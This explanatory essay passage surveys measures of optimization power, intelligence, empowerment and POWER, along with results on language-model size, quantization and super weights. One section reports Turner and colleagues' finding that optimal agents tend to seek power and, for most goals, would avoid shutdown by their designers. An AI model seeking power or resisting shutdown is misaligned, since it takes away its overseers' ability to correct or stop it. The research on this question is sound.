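The score depends on three choices that someone has to make before calculating it: how to rank the outcomes, how to divide them up and what to assume would have happened by default.

The choice of ranking can change the score even for the dial. If positions closer to 0 rank higher, position 1 ties with position 7 for second place. Three of the eight positions are then at least as good as position 1, so the regulator that always stops there scores 1.42 bits instead of 0. If someone could choose the ranking after seeing the outcome, they could give any outcome the maximum score. For example, any sequence of thirty coin flips would score 30 bits for a mind that wanted exactly that sequence.

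Yudkowsky answers this problem by requiring that explaining events by a goal make their description shorter. Specifying an arbitrary sequence of thirty coin flips takes 30 bits, and saying that a mind wanted that sequence doesn't shorten the description. A sequence of thirty heads has a much shorter description, but so does the hypothesis that the coin always lands heads. He therefore adds that the explanation by goals must also do better than any simple mechanical account. It does better when we can predict where a system will end up but not the steps it will take, as with a strong chess player.

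If the score only counts outcomes, it depends on how we divide them. Suppose we split the worst of eight outcomes into 1,000 different versions. The best outcome is now one of 1,007, and its score rises from 3 bits to almost 10, although the agent has done nothing new. If we instead split the best outcome into 1,000 equally good versions, its score falls to about 0.01 bits. Tim Tyler made a related point about search in his comments on the post. If we search for a program that compresses the human genome, allowing candidates of up to ten gigabytes instead of one raises the score, but it doesn't make the program harder to find, because the good solutions are short.

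With a default distribution, the measure no longer depends on how finely outcomes are divided, since splitting an outcome into versions leaves its total probability unchanged. But someone has to supply the distribution. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right default is "the entire problem, basically", and gave the example of getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A measure that counts all states equally gives both the same score, and to build one that reflects the difference, we would have to know in advance how hard each is.

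The score can also differ from intelligence in the ordinary sense. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now achieve far more than Einstein, so he has more optimization power, but he is no cleverer than before. Conversely, an AI that wants only to stop a particular coin from landing heads can score no more than about 1 bit, even if it destroys the coin and then builds vast machinery to check that the coin is gone.

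Another commenter compared two tasks that each require an output of ten million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form a music file that sounds good. Many more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, but the task seems much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy because people immediately see how to write a short program for it, but that it would be the harder of the two for someone who could only submit strings to a tester. In his view, how impressive a solution looks to humans is a more complicated quantity than optimization power.

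The example also shows that the number of states is not a reliable measure of optimization power. A program that prints the same digit ten million times needs little more than a counter, and its optimization power is almost ten million bits. A random string averages far less than 1 bit on the same task, because its chance of success is negligible.

### Attempts to repair the measure

A ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three outcomes always scores 0.58 bits, whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore tries to use utilities, numbers that express how strongly an agent prefers each outcome. The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, so only ratios of differences between utilities have meaning. A good measure should not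 change when the zero or unit does.

The post's own candidate measure subtracts the worst outcome's utility from every utility, then scores the achieved outcome by the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good. The score doesn't depend on the utility scale's zero or unit, but the measure doesn't handle the case that prompted it. In that case there are three outcomes, and the worst now contributes nothing to the total. The top two therefore contribute all of it, and the second best scores 0 bits however good it is.

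The candidate also depends on outcomes that cannot happen. Take three equally likely outcomes with utilities 0, 9 and 10, so that the best scores 0.93 bits. Adding a catastrophe with a probability of zero and a utility of minus a billion raises that score to about 1.58 bits, which is Yudkowsky's original score, because the differences among the real outcomes become negligible beside their distance from the catastrophe. The post claims instead that such additions can make the score arbitrarily low.

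The post also examines a construction by John Wentworth, which turns any utility function into a probability distribution so that maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing the length of a coded message. An action then gains one bit for every extra unit of expected utility, so doubling the scale of the utility function doubles the number of bits. Such attempts have a general problem. If a score is an average over outcomes and always rises with expected utility, then by the theorem that defines utility, it is itself a utility function for the same preferences, with some choice of zero and unit. It therefore cannot contain new information about how hard the outcome was to reach.

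*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure based on behaviour instead of outcomes. It applies to decision models with explicit causes and effects, and can be calculated for a known utility function or a class of possible ones. The measure is how much better a goal predicts an agent's choices than assuming the agent chooses uniformly at random. An agent that does choose at random scores zero, so the 1.09-bit allowance for luck is no longer needed. The measure still requires a list of the available actions, and because it measures how goal-directed behaviour is, a weak agent can also score highly.

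### Doing well in many environments

Yudkowsky did not equate intelligence with optimization power on one task. In the 2008 discussion he said so to the economist Robin Hanson, who had asked how the measure differed from wealth or power. A common way to make the idea more general is to require success in many settings. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where they summarized definitions from across the cognitive sciences as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) call this the "optimization power" concept of intelligence, though Legg and Hutter's formula averages rewards and does not use Yudkowsky's logarithm:

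$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, each of which sends the agent observations and rewards in response to its actions. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, scaled so that the maximum is 1. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more.

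Suppose only three environments existed, each with two buttons. In the first, the left button always gives the reward. In the second, the right button always does, and in the third, the rewarded button alternates. If the environments' shortest programs are 10, 10 and 12 bits long, their weights are 4/4,096, 4/4,096 and 1/4,096. An agent that presses at random gets half the reward in each environment, for a total of 4.5/4,096. An agent that always presses left gets all the reward in the first environment, none in the second and half in the third, which gives the same total. An agent that tries both buttons and works out the pattern gets close to 9/4,096.

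The agent's internal states do not appear in the formula, since $K$ measures the complexity of the environment, but they affect the score indirectly. An agent needs at least two states to follow the alternating pattern, and more to learn which of the three environments it is in. A million states beyond that would not raise its score here, but in the full sum there is always some more complex environment where extra memory could help an agent that used it well. Legg and Hutter considered adding a limit on computing resources to the definition and decided against it. They also pointed out that a random agent can earn high rewards in environments that give them regardless of its actions, but will generally do badly because it exploits no regularities.

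How badly an agent scores depends on the weight given to each environment. The weights are based on Kolmogorov complexity, which varies with the universal Turing machine, in effect the programming language, in which the programs are written. A language with a very short command for an environment that rewards pressing the left button could give that environment nearly all the weight. An agent that always presses left would then beat one that learns which button to press, because the learner wastes a few presses on the other button. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless the choice of machine is constrained.

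Hibbard also proved a No Free Lunch result for a version of the measure with finite machines. Results of this kind show that all agents do equally well on average when no environment counts for more than another. Suppose every sequence of paying buttons in the button game is equally likely. The next payment is then equally likely to come from either button, whatever the agent has seen, so the random agent and the best learner both average half the reward. A random agent therefore scores poorly on Legg and Hutter's measure only because the measure gives more weight to environments with patterns.

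### Efficiency in the use of resources

At the end of *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", and he explained the definition the next day. "Cross-domain" excludes systems like Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue could only play chess, so Kasparov could have defeated it outside the game by kicking the computer off the table. "Efficient" excludes natural selection, which works in many domains but needs millions of trials where an engineer might need one.

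Yudkowsky was partly responding to a proposal close to the idea that more states mean more intelligence. A senior AI researcher had suggested measuring an AI system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensor bandwidth. Yudkowsky thought resources should count against a system's intelligence, and suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) quotes a similar, earlier definition by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who described intelligence as the ability to use limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. On this approach, internal states appear in the denominator, so if two systems get the same results, the one with fewer states is more intelligent.

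Yudkowsky gave no exact formula, and simple division can rate a random device as more intelligent than a perfect selector. Suppose we divide the score on eight ranked outcomes by the number of bits of storage. A perfect selector with 3 bits of storage gets 1 bit of optimization per bit of storage, while a device with 1 bit of storage that picks at random, using noise from outside, gets 1.09 on average. Subtracting the average score from random choice before dividing corrects the order, giving the perfect selector 0.64 and the random device 0. The requirement to succeed across domains would also count against the random device, since it does no better than chance in any of them.

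François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, counted a different resource in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill by building in knowledge or by supplying enough training data. What should count is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and what it has experienced. In simplified notation, his measure is

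$$\text{intelligence} = \operatorname*{average}_{T}\left[\,\omega_T \sum_{C} p_C\, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right].$$

The average covers a chosen set of tasks $T$, each with a weight $\omega_T$ for the value of skill at it. The sum covers the training histories $C$ that bring the system to a required skill level, each with its probability $p_C$. $P_T$ stands for priors, the information about the task's solution that the system started with, and $E_{T,C}$ for the information about the solution that it gained from training. The numerator, $GD_{T,C}$, is the generalization difficulty, which is how much of the solution the training examples leave for the system to work out.

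If a task's generalization difficulty is 0.5 and the weights are ignored, a program whose developer built in 90% of the solution, and which learned nothing from training, scores 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. A program that began with 10% and gained 20% from training scores 0.5/0.3, or 1.67, for reaching the same skill. If the training examples had included every answer on the test, the generalization difficulty would be 0, and so would both scores.

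The required skill level for each task has to be set above what guessing can achieve, so that a random agent adds nothing to the sum. In Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, the solver sees a few examples of coloured grids and must produce a new grid exactly. Filling a 10-by-10 grid at random from ten colours has a 1 in $10^{100}$ chance of giving the right answer.

Chollet's formula has no term for the number of internal states, and he deliberately left out efficiency in computation, time and energy to concentrate on information. States affect the score through what they contain. Filling a disk with random bits would not change the score, because the bits hold no information about any solution, but filling it with answers to the tasks would increase the priors and so reduce the score for the same skill.

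## How many outcomes an agent can bring about

The best argument for linking variety to capability is based on the number of outcomes a system can reliably cause, not the number of its internal states. Players of the board game Othello use a rough version of this count called mobility, which is the number of moves open to a player. On average, a player with more mobility has a better position. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) describes the same pattern in the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's status in its group and the money in a person's bank account. More of any of these gives the organism more options.

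Counting an agent's actions does not show how many outcomes it can bring about, because several actions can have the same result and one action can have different results on different occasions. A companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, describes a hypothetical agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result, so it has no control over the world. An agent that can reliably force the world into either of two states that it can tell apart has two options, however many actions that takes.

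### Empowerment

Klyubin and his colleagues turned this idea into a measure called empowerment. Let $A$ be a sequence of $n$ actions and $S$ what the agent's sensors register afterwards. Then

$$\text{empowerment} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S) = \max_{p(a)}\,\left[H(S) - H(S|A)\right],$$

where the maximum is over all the ways of distributing probability among the action sequences. Information theorists call this quantity a channel capacity. Here the channel runs from the agent's actions, through the world, to its sensors.

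If every action has one definite result, $H(S|A)$ is zero. The maximum then occurs when all reachable results are equally likely, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can reach. For example, suppose an agent on an endless grid can step in four directions or stay put, and senses its own position. It has 3,125 possible sequences of five moves, or 11.6 bits, but these lead to only 61 squares, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits.

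Adding a box that the agent can push raises its empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because the agent can choose where the box ends up as well as where it stands. If the agent cannot sense the box, empowerment stays at 5.93 bits. An immovable box lowers empowerment to 5.86 bits at worst, because it blocks some squares. The agent has the same five actions in all these cases.

The formula doesn't include internal states. They can matter indirectly, since a machine with two states has at most two responses, but states that never affect an action don't increase empowerment. The disk of random bits on the shelf has no actions to choose between, so its empowerment is zero.

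### Noise in the world and noise in the choice

A display that shows a random digit every second, whatever button anyone presses, goes through ten different states. Knowing which button was pressed does not reduce uncertainty about the digit, so $H(S)$ and $H(S|A)$ are both 3.3 bits, and their difference is zero however the buttons are chosen. A noise source scores zero because its varied outcomes do not depend on any action.

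Partial noise gives a score in between. If one button turns on a red light and another a green light, but each turns on the wrong light 10% of the time, empowerment is 0.53 bits instead of 1, the same as for the sensor that was wrong in 10% of rounds.

Randomness in the agent's choices does not lower its empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compared calculating empowerment to removing an agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" left behind. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge* makes a similar point about people.

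That 2026 paper uses the maximizing choice of actions to score a person's situation, not to model what the person will do.

Empowerment doesn't measure how well an agent uses what it detects, as the dial from the earlier sections shows. Once the push has happened, a regulator that can turn the pointer back by any number of places can put it in any of eight positions, so its empowerment is 3 bits, whether it copies the push or responds at random. The regulator that can turn the pointer only 0 or 4 places has 1 bit, yet it hits the target twice as often as the random one because it chooses its turn according to the push it detects.

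### The lock

A lock with a four-digit code has 10,000 possible codes, so the possible actions amount to 13.3 bits. If the outcome of interest is whether the lock opens, there are only two outcomes, and empowerment can be at most 1 bit. It reaches 1 bit because the right code always opens the lock and any other code leaves it shut.

Someone who knows the code and someone who does not can press the same keys, and the lock responds to the keys in the same way, so both have 1 bit of empowerment. But the person who knows the code can open the lock whenever she wants to, while the other opens it, on average, once in 10,000 random tries. If the code had six digits, both would still have 1 bit, but the second person's chance on each try would fall to one in a million.

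The figure of 1 bit depends on what counts as an outcome. If the lock has a screen showing the digits entered, and we count what it shows as the outcome, there are 10,000 outcomes and both people have 13.3 bits. Klyubin and his colleagues raised the same difficulty with turning a page with the left hand or the right. Both actions have the same result if we look only at the page, but different results if we include what the reader feels.

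A different version of the measure does separate the two people. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, the control an agent could have in principle, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. Someone who doesn't know the code believes every code has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of working. Their choice of code therefore makes no difference to the outcome they expect, and their subjective empowerment is zero. Learning the code raises it to 1 bit.

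Empowerment calculated without knowledge of the state of the world is never higher than the average calculated with that knowledge (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013). For the lock, empowerment is 0 without that knowledge and averages 1 with it.

Subjective empowerment still differs from capability, because beliefs can be wrong. A man who is sure the code is 1234 when it is 7070 has 1 bit of subjective empowerment, but he will not open the lock by acting on his belief.

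More time can make up for missing knowledge. If the lock stays open once opened, someone with time to enter 5,000 different codes has an even chance of opening it, which gives about 0.32 bits of subjective empowerment. With time for all 10,000, they have almost exactly 1 bit. A lock that allows only three tries keeps strangers out by limiting this search, although they can still choose from all 10,000 codes.

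Empowerment also does not measure how hard it is to choose the right action. Opening the lock at will counts as 13.3 bits of optimization power if the default is a random try, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls empowerment "a measure of possibility, not actual reward", which fits the lock because it is possible for either person to enter the right code.

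### Power over many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proposed a measure that brings in goals. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of them. Their setting is a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states and its action in each state determines, perhaps with some randomness, where it goes next. A goal is a reward function $R$, which gives each state a number. The measure, which they write in capitals to keep it apart from the ordinary word, is

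$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total reward the best policy would collect starting from state $s$, with each later step counting $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the fraction turns the total into an average per step. $\mathbb{E}_R$ averages over the goals the agent might have.

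Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there can choose the larger of two such numbers, which averages 2/3. With $n$ such states to choose from, the average is $n/(n+1)$. Each additional state increases POWER by less than the one before, and the thousandth adds about a millionth.

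Turner and colleagues proved a more general version of this. A state that offers copies of all the useful options at another state, and perhaps more, has at least as much POWER as that state for most ways of assigning rewards to states. They also proved that in many environments most goals make it optimal to keep options open. In the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of others within reach. For most reward functions, an agent that maximizes its average reward over the long run would therefore avoid the ghost, even if its reward did not depend on the game's usual score. They concluded that, for most reward functions, such an agent would also avoid being shut down by its designers.

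The asterisk in $V^*_R$, which stands for the best possible policy, links options to achievement. For the lock, suppose that open and shut each have a random value between 0 and 1, and that the choice is permanent. The POWER of the situation is 2/3 for anyone at the lock, because the best policy includes entering the right code. But a person who does not know the code gets an average of 1/2, the same as someone with no choice.

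Turner and colleagues saw this problem and illustrated it with a lottery. Some policy has any given reader of their paper pick the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say that the reader has the power to win. They then worked through an environment where an agent can go left or right and has an astronomical number of actions at each place. On the left, half the actions lead to one end state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third end state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. The right has three end states and a POWER of 3/4, while the left has two end states and a POWER of 2/3. An agent that has learned about the environment by acting at random will almost certainly not have found the actions that lead to the third and fourth end states. For that agent, the right is worth 1/2 and the left is worth 2/3, so it does better on the side with fewer end states.

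To fix this, they replace the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows. From the starting point, an agent that acts at random then scores 1/2. One that knows how to reach three of the five end states scores 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five scores 5/6. The environment has five end states in every case, and the score rises only because the agent's policy improves. This version measures capability much better than the original, but it requires knowing how the agent would pursue each goal, which we can't learn by counting options.

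The theorems about seeking power apply to the original version. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to apply to trained systems too, since training aims to bring policies closer to optimal. They also warned that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

### What a system can do and what it will do

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, apply Ashby's law to AI and draw a distinction like the one between the lock and its user. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. One of their four requirements for control is requisite variety, which they divide into intrinsic variety (what a system can do) and effective variety (what it will do). A heating system that could warm a room in a blizzard has less effective variety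 than intrinsic variety if its settings never let it run at full power. They say Ashby's law is about effective variety, which has to match the variety of the environment.

They use the word "variety" broadly. On their account, a heater too weak for a blizzard lacks variety, and so does a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year. The thermostat fits Ashby's theory fairly well, because infrequent measurements limit how much information about the disturbances can reach the response. Heating power fits less well, because it doesn't measure how many distinguishable states the heater has. A one-kilowatt heater with a hundred settings has far more responses than a ten-kilowatt heater with a single switch, but if the room needs eight kilowatts in a blizzard, only the second can keep it warm. The weak heater lacks one particular response, and adding more settings below one kilowatt would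 not supply it.

It is also unclear whether effective variety measures how many different responses a system makes or how well they work. "What a system will do" suggests the number of responses. On that reading, the random regulator on the dial has the maximum effective variety, although it rarely succeeds. If the pushes ranged only from 0 to 3, the copying regulator would use four responses and succeed every time, while the random one would still use eight.

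Other passages suggest that effective variety means fitness. Chin and colleagues write that a system needs the "correct mappings" from inputs to outputs and, in their summary, that every plausible state of the environment needs an appropriate action. A system that had these actions and always took the appropriate one would be in control almost by definition, so matching variety would add nothing to the explanation. It is more useful to read effective variety as an amount and to treat fitness as part of another of their requirements, a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. Effective variety is then necessary where the law's condition holds, but it doesn't guarantee that the system does the right thing.

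Intrinsic variety still matters when guarding against a system that might choose its actions adversarially, because the system could later use options it never uses today.

### Variety and alignment

Chin and colleagues also describe a trade-off in giving a subordinate more variety. The subordinate can deal better with disturbances, but it also has more ways to act against the goals of whoever is in charge. Rules that enforce alignment typically reduce its effective variety. For example, a delivery company rarely gives its drivers unlimited discretion, and management may see a trade union as a source of misalignment because it widens the drivers' options. Chin and colleagues allow for exceptions, where one party needs more variety to help another. They also cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's control paradox, in which an institution has to give up some control at a lower level to keep it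 at a higher one. For example, managers who restrict knowledge workers too tightly may not get the solutions they hired those workers to find.

The trade-off exists when alignment removes options. But alignment can also change which options a system selects, and this need not remove any. A driver who comes to care about punctuality can still take every road she could take before. In the dial example, the copying regulator has no discretion, since the push fully determines its response, yet it uses all eight responses.

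Even a ban may remove actions without removing outcomes. The agent on the grid has 3,125 possible sequences of five moves, which lead to 61 squares. A rule that allowed only one route to each square would forbid 3,064 of these sequences and leave the agent's empowerment at 5.93 bits. But if something blocked the permitted route to a square, the agent could no longer reach it. Similarly, a company that fixes its drivers' routes can still reach every customer on an ordinary day, but it loses deliveries when a road closes.

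## What neural networks show about size and capability

Neural networks are a good test of whether more states make a system more capable, because their states are easy to count. A network's behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights or parameters. A large language model uses them to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Many developers publish their models' weights, so researchers can count the possible combinations of values, change some weights and measure the effect.

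### Before and after training

Llama-7B, which Meta released in 2023, has about 7 billion weights of 16 bits each, or 112 billion bits. The weights start as random numbers. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's predictions with the token that comes next, and adjusts the weights to make that token more likely. The weights have as many possible settings after training as before.

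Training changes how well the network predicts. The usual measure is perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave as much uncertainty as the network's predictions do. An untrained network spreads its probability almost evenly over its vocabulary. Llama-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so its untrained perplexity is about 32,000, or 15 bits of uncertainty per token. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a perplexity of 5.67 for the trained network on a standard set of Wikipedia text, or 2.5 bits per token.

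An untrained copy of a network calculates as many activations, the numbers produced while processing a text, as the trained network does, and at the same precision. Counting activations therefore doesn't distinguish the two, though it may seem better than counting weights, which stop changing once training ends.

### Fewer bits per weight

Developers often round a trained model's weights to save memory, a step called quantization. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, and a scale factor shared by a group of weights converts these values back to roughly the original range. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 in a model with 70 billion weights removes about 840 billion bits of variety, three-quarters of the total.

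Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, measured how storing weights in fewer bits affects Meta's Llama-3.1 models. The 70-billion-weight model's average score fell from 84.4 to 84.0 on one set of benchmarks and from 41.7 to 40.6 on a harder set. Its score on a programming test rose from 79.7 to 80.5. The largest model, with 405 billion weights, lost about 4.9 trillion bits, and its average on the first set fell from 86.79 to 86.78.

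Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, tested newer but smaller models that write out their reasoning before answering. Qwen3-30B, with about 30 billion weights, averaged 74.8 on six reasoning benchmarks at 16 bits and 74.6 at 4 bits with a rounding method called GPTQ. They used at most 100 questions per benchmark, so differences of a point or so mean little. A more fragile 4-billion-weight model from the same family scored 72.5 at 16 bits, but at 3 bits it scored 67.1 with GPTQ and 45.7 with another method, AWQ. Both 3-bit versions have the same number of possible settings, so the 21-point gap comes from which setting each method chose.

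Quantization can also do damage that average accuracy hides. Lian and colleagues found that the 3-bit AWQ version of the small model wrote almost four times as much reasoning as the original. Even at 4 bits, a quantized model took 292 seconds to finish one benchmark that the original finished in 285, because it wrote more. *Compress and Forget* (2026) found that 4-bit rounding lowered overall scores on a memory task by only 1.1 to 2.4 points, but by much more when earlier items in the text competed with the one the model had to recall. On medical benchmarks, *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found negligible losses at 8 bits and substantial losses at 4 bits that varied by model. Precision therefore affects a trained network's performance, but the loss isn't proportional to the number of bits removed.

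### One weight in seven billion

Yu and colleagues found that setting a single weight in Llama-7B to zero cut the model's average score on seven benchmarks from 70.1 to 35.1. Guessing would score about 29. Zeroing 7,000 of the model's other largest weights, including some larger than that one, lowered the average by less than a point. The table compares these results with those from quantizing the 70-billion-weight model, counting 16 bits for each weight set to zero.

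| Change | Bits of variety removed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, 16 bits per weight to 4 | 840 billion | 84.4 to 84.0 |
| Llama-7B, 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 112,000 | 70.1 to 69.2 |
| Llama-7B, one "super weight" set to zero | 16 | 70.1 to 35.1 |

The critical weight, which Yu and colleagues call a super weight, multiplies an already large activation into an enormous one that persists through the rest of the network. Among other effects, it lowers the probability of very common words. When prompted with "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigned "cold" a probability of 81.4%, but without the weight, the model's top prediction was "the", at 9%. Restoring the enormous activation by hand brought the average score back only to about 50, so the weight must also work in other ways.

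Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) confirmed the collapse in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. They zeroed the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for five models, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all five. In OLMo-7B it rose from 9.59 to 42,024, close to the level of a network that treats all of its roughly 50,000 tokens as equally likely. In five other models they chose the weights by size alone, and removing them had no measurable effect. Those models may still have super weights, because Yu and colleagues found theirs by looking for spikes in the activations, and the largest weights are often harmless.

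Subramanian and colleagues also tried to improve OLMo-1B, a model with 1.3 billion weights, by training only some of them on school science questions. The model scored 61% before this training. When they trained 4,096 of the weights they had classed as super weights and froze the rest, its score fell to 26%, about the same as guessing among four options. When they instead trained the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same layers, its score rose to 64%.

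Other weights can also take over the function of a super weight. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, describes an attempt to repair OLMo-1B after one such weight was deleted. Training a small patch to one row of the network recovered about 93% of the lost performance. The patch spread the function over a different set of weights instead of recreating the original one.

### More varied outputs

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and a program then picks a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature, $t$, makes the pick more or less random. If the model gives token $x$ a probability of $Q(x)$, the adjusted probability, as given in *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025), is

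$$Q_t(x) = \frac{Q(x)^{1/t}}{\sum_i Q(x_i)^{1/t}}.$$

At $t = 1$ the probabilities don't change. As $t$ rises, they approach equality, and as $t$ falls towards zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, and the first is correct. The entropy of the choice is 0.88 bits. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become 59%, 26% and 15%, and the entropy rises to 1.36 bits. If a calculation took ten such steps and every one had to be right, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would reduce the chance of finishing correctly from 11% to 0.5%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would increase that chance to 68%.

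*Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 and found that outputs became more diverse as it rose. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) found that high-temperature sampling made mathematical reasoning worse, and traced the loss to wrong choices at a few sensitive points in the text. They trained a small classifier to predict those points, then always took the most likely token there and sampled freely elsewhere. This gave a better balance of variety and accuracy.

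Some tasks are less sensitive to temperature. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested four models on 1,094 factual questions at temperatures of 0 and 1, and found that the share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point. If a model gives a fact a probability near 100%, temperatures in that range hardly change that probability.

Varied outputs are useful when something can check them. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) studied a setting in which a model makes $K$ attempts at a question and succeeds if any of them is right, so only the best attempt counts, as in the earlier calculation of the best of $N$ random picks. The best temperature depends on $K$, and mixing several temperatures does better than any single one, though usually only modestly.

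### Small models that match larger ones

If the number of weights alone determined capability, a small model could match a larger one only by chance. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) compares models using a ratio called capability density. The researchers trained a series of small reference models and combined the results with scores from well-trained public models to estimate how many weights a reference model would need to reach any given score. A model's density is the estimate for its score divided by its actual number of weights. For example, a model with 2 billion weights that performs like a 6-billion-weight reference model has a density of 3.

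Among 29 models with public weights, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, equalled or beat Mistral-7B, which was released four months earlier and has about three times as many weights. Tsinghua University's article *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* reports that the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. At that rate, density would grow about 170-fold over the 26 months of that study. Xiao and colleagues warn that the rate depends on the benchmarks and the reference models. They also found that shrinking an existing model usually lowers its density, so the gains came from better training and design, not from discarding unused weights.

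The research organisation Epoch AI found a similar pattern in 2025. It estimated that models small enough to run on one gaming graphics card matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Its data include scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions with four options each, so guessing gives 25%:

| Model | Released | Weights | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 1.8 trillion (not confirmed by OpenAI) | 31% |
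| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 8 billion | 30% |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 15 billion | 57.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | May 2025 | 8.2 billion | 61% |

The last model's weight count is less than 1/200 of the figure given for GPT-4. But its developer trained it partly on reasoning written by a much larger model, so its skill still depended on a large model. Epoch AI also warns that small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, with 4.2 billion weights, scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, but on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge, it scored 52% to Claude's 77%.

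### Size as a resource for selection

Tests of factual recall give the best evidence that the number of weights matters in itself. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions about facts that a model cannot work out, such as the year an obscure museum opened. Even someone who can guess the era needs about 9 bits of information to identify the year. Li compared 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights and found that accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of size, which accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy.

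Newer models had no clear advantage in factual recall over older ones of the same size. If recall had followed the densing trend, accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month at a fixed size. Li estimated a rise of 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. His explanation is that better training can compress skills such as reasoning into fewer weights, but each arbitrary fact takes up space. The studies he cites estimate that models can store 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per weight.

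In the preprint, Li dropped questions that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right, which probably makes the relation between score and size look somewhat stronger. Size estimates based on this relation can also be off by a factor of about three in either direction for individual models.

Scaling laws describe how size and training work together. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at the AI company DeepMind and fitted the formula

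$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$L$ is the loss, the average prediction error, so lower is better. $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens in the training text. $E$ is the error that would remain however large the model and the data became. The other two terms are the errors due to limited size and limited data. Xiao and colleagues use the same formula without $E$ for their reference models.

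DeepMind had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with a quarter as many weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using a similar amount of computation:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss due to limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss due to limited data | 0.25 | 0.16 |
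| Total loss, including $E$ = 1.69 | 1.99 | 1.94 |
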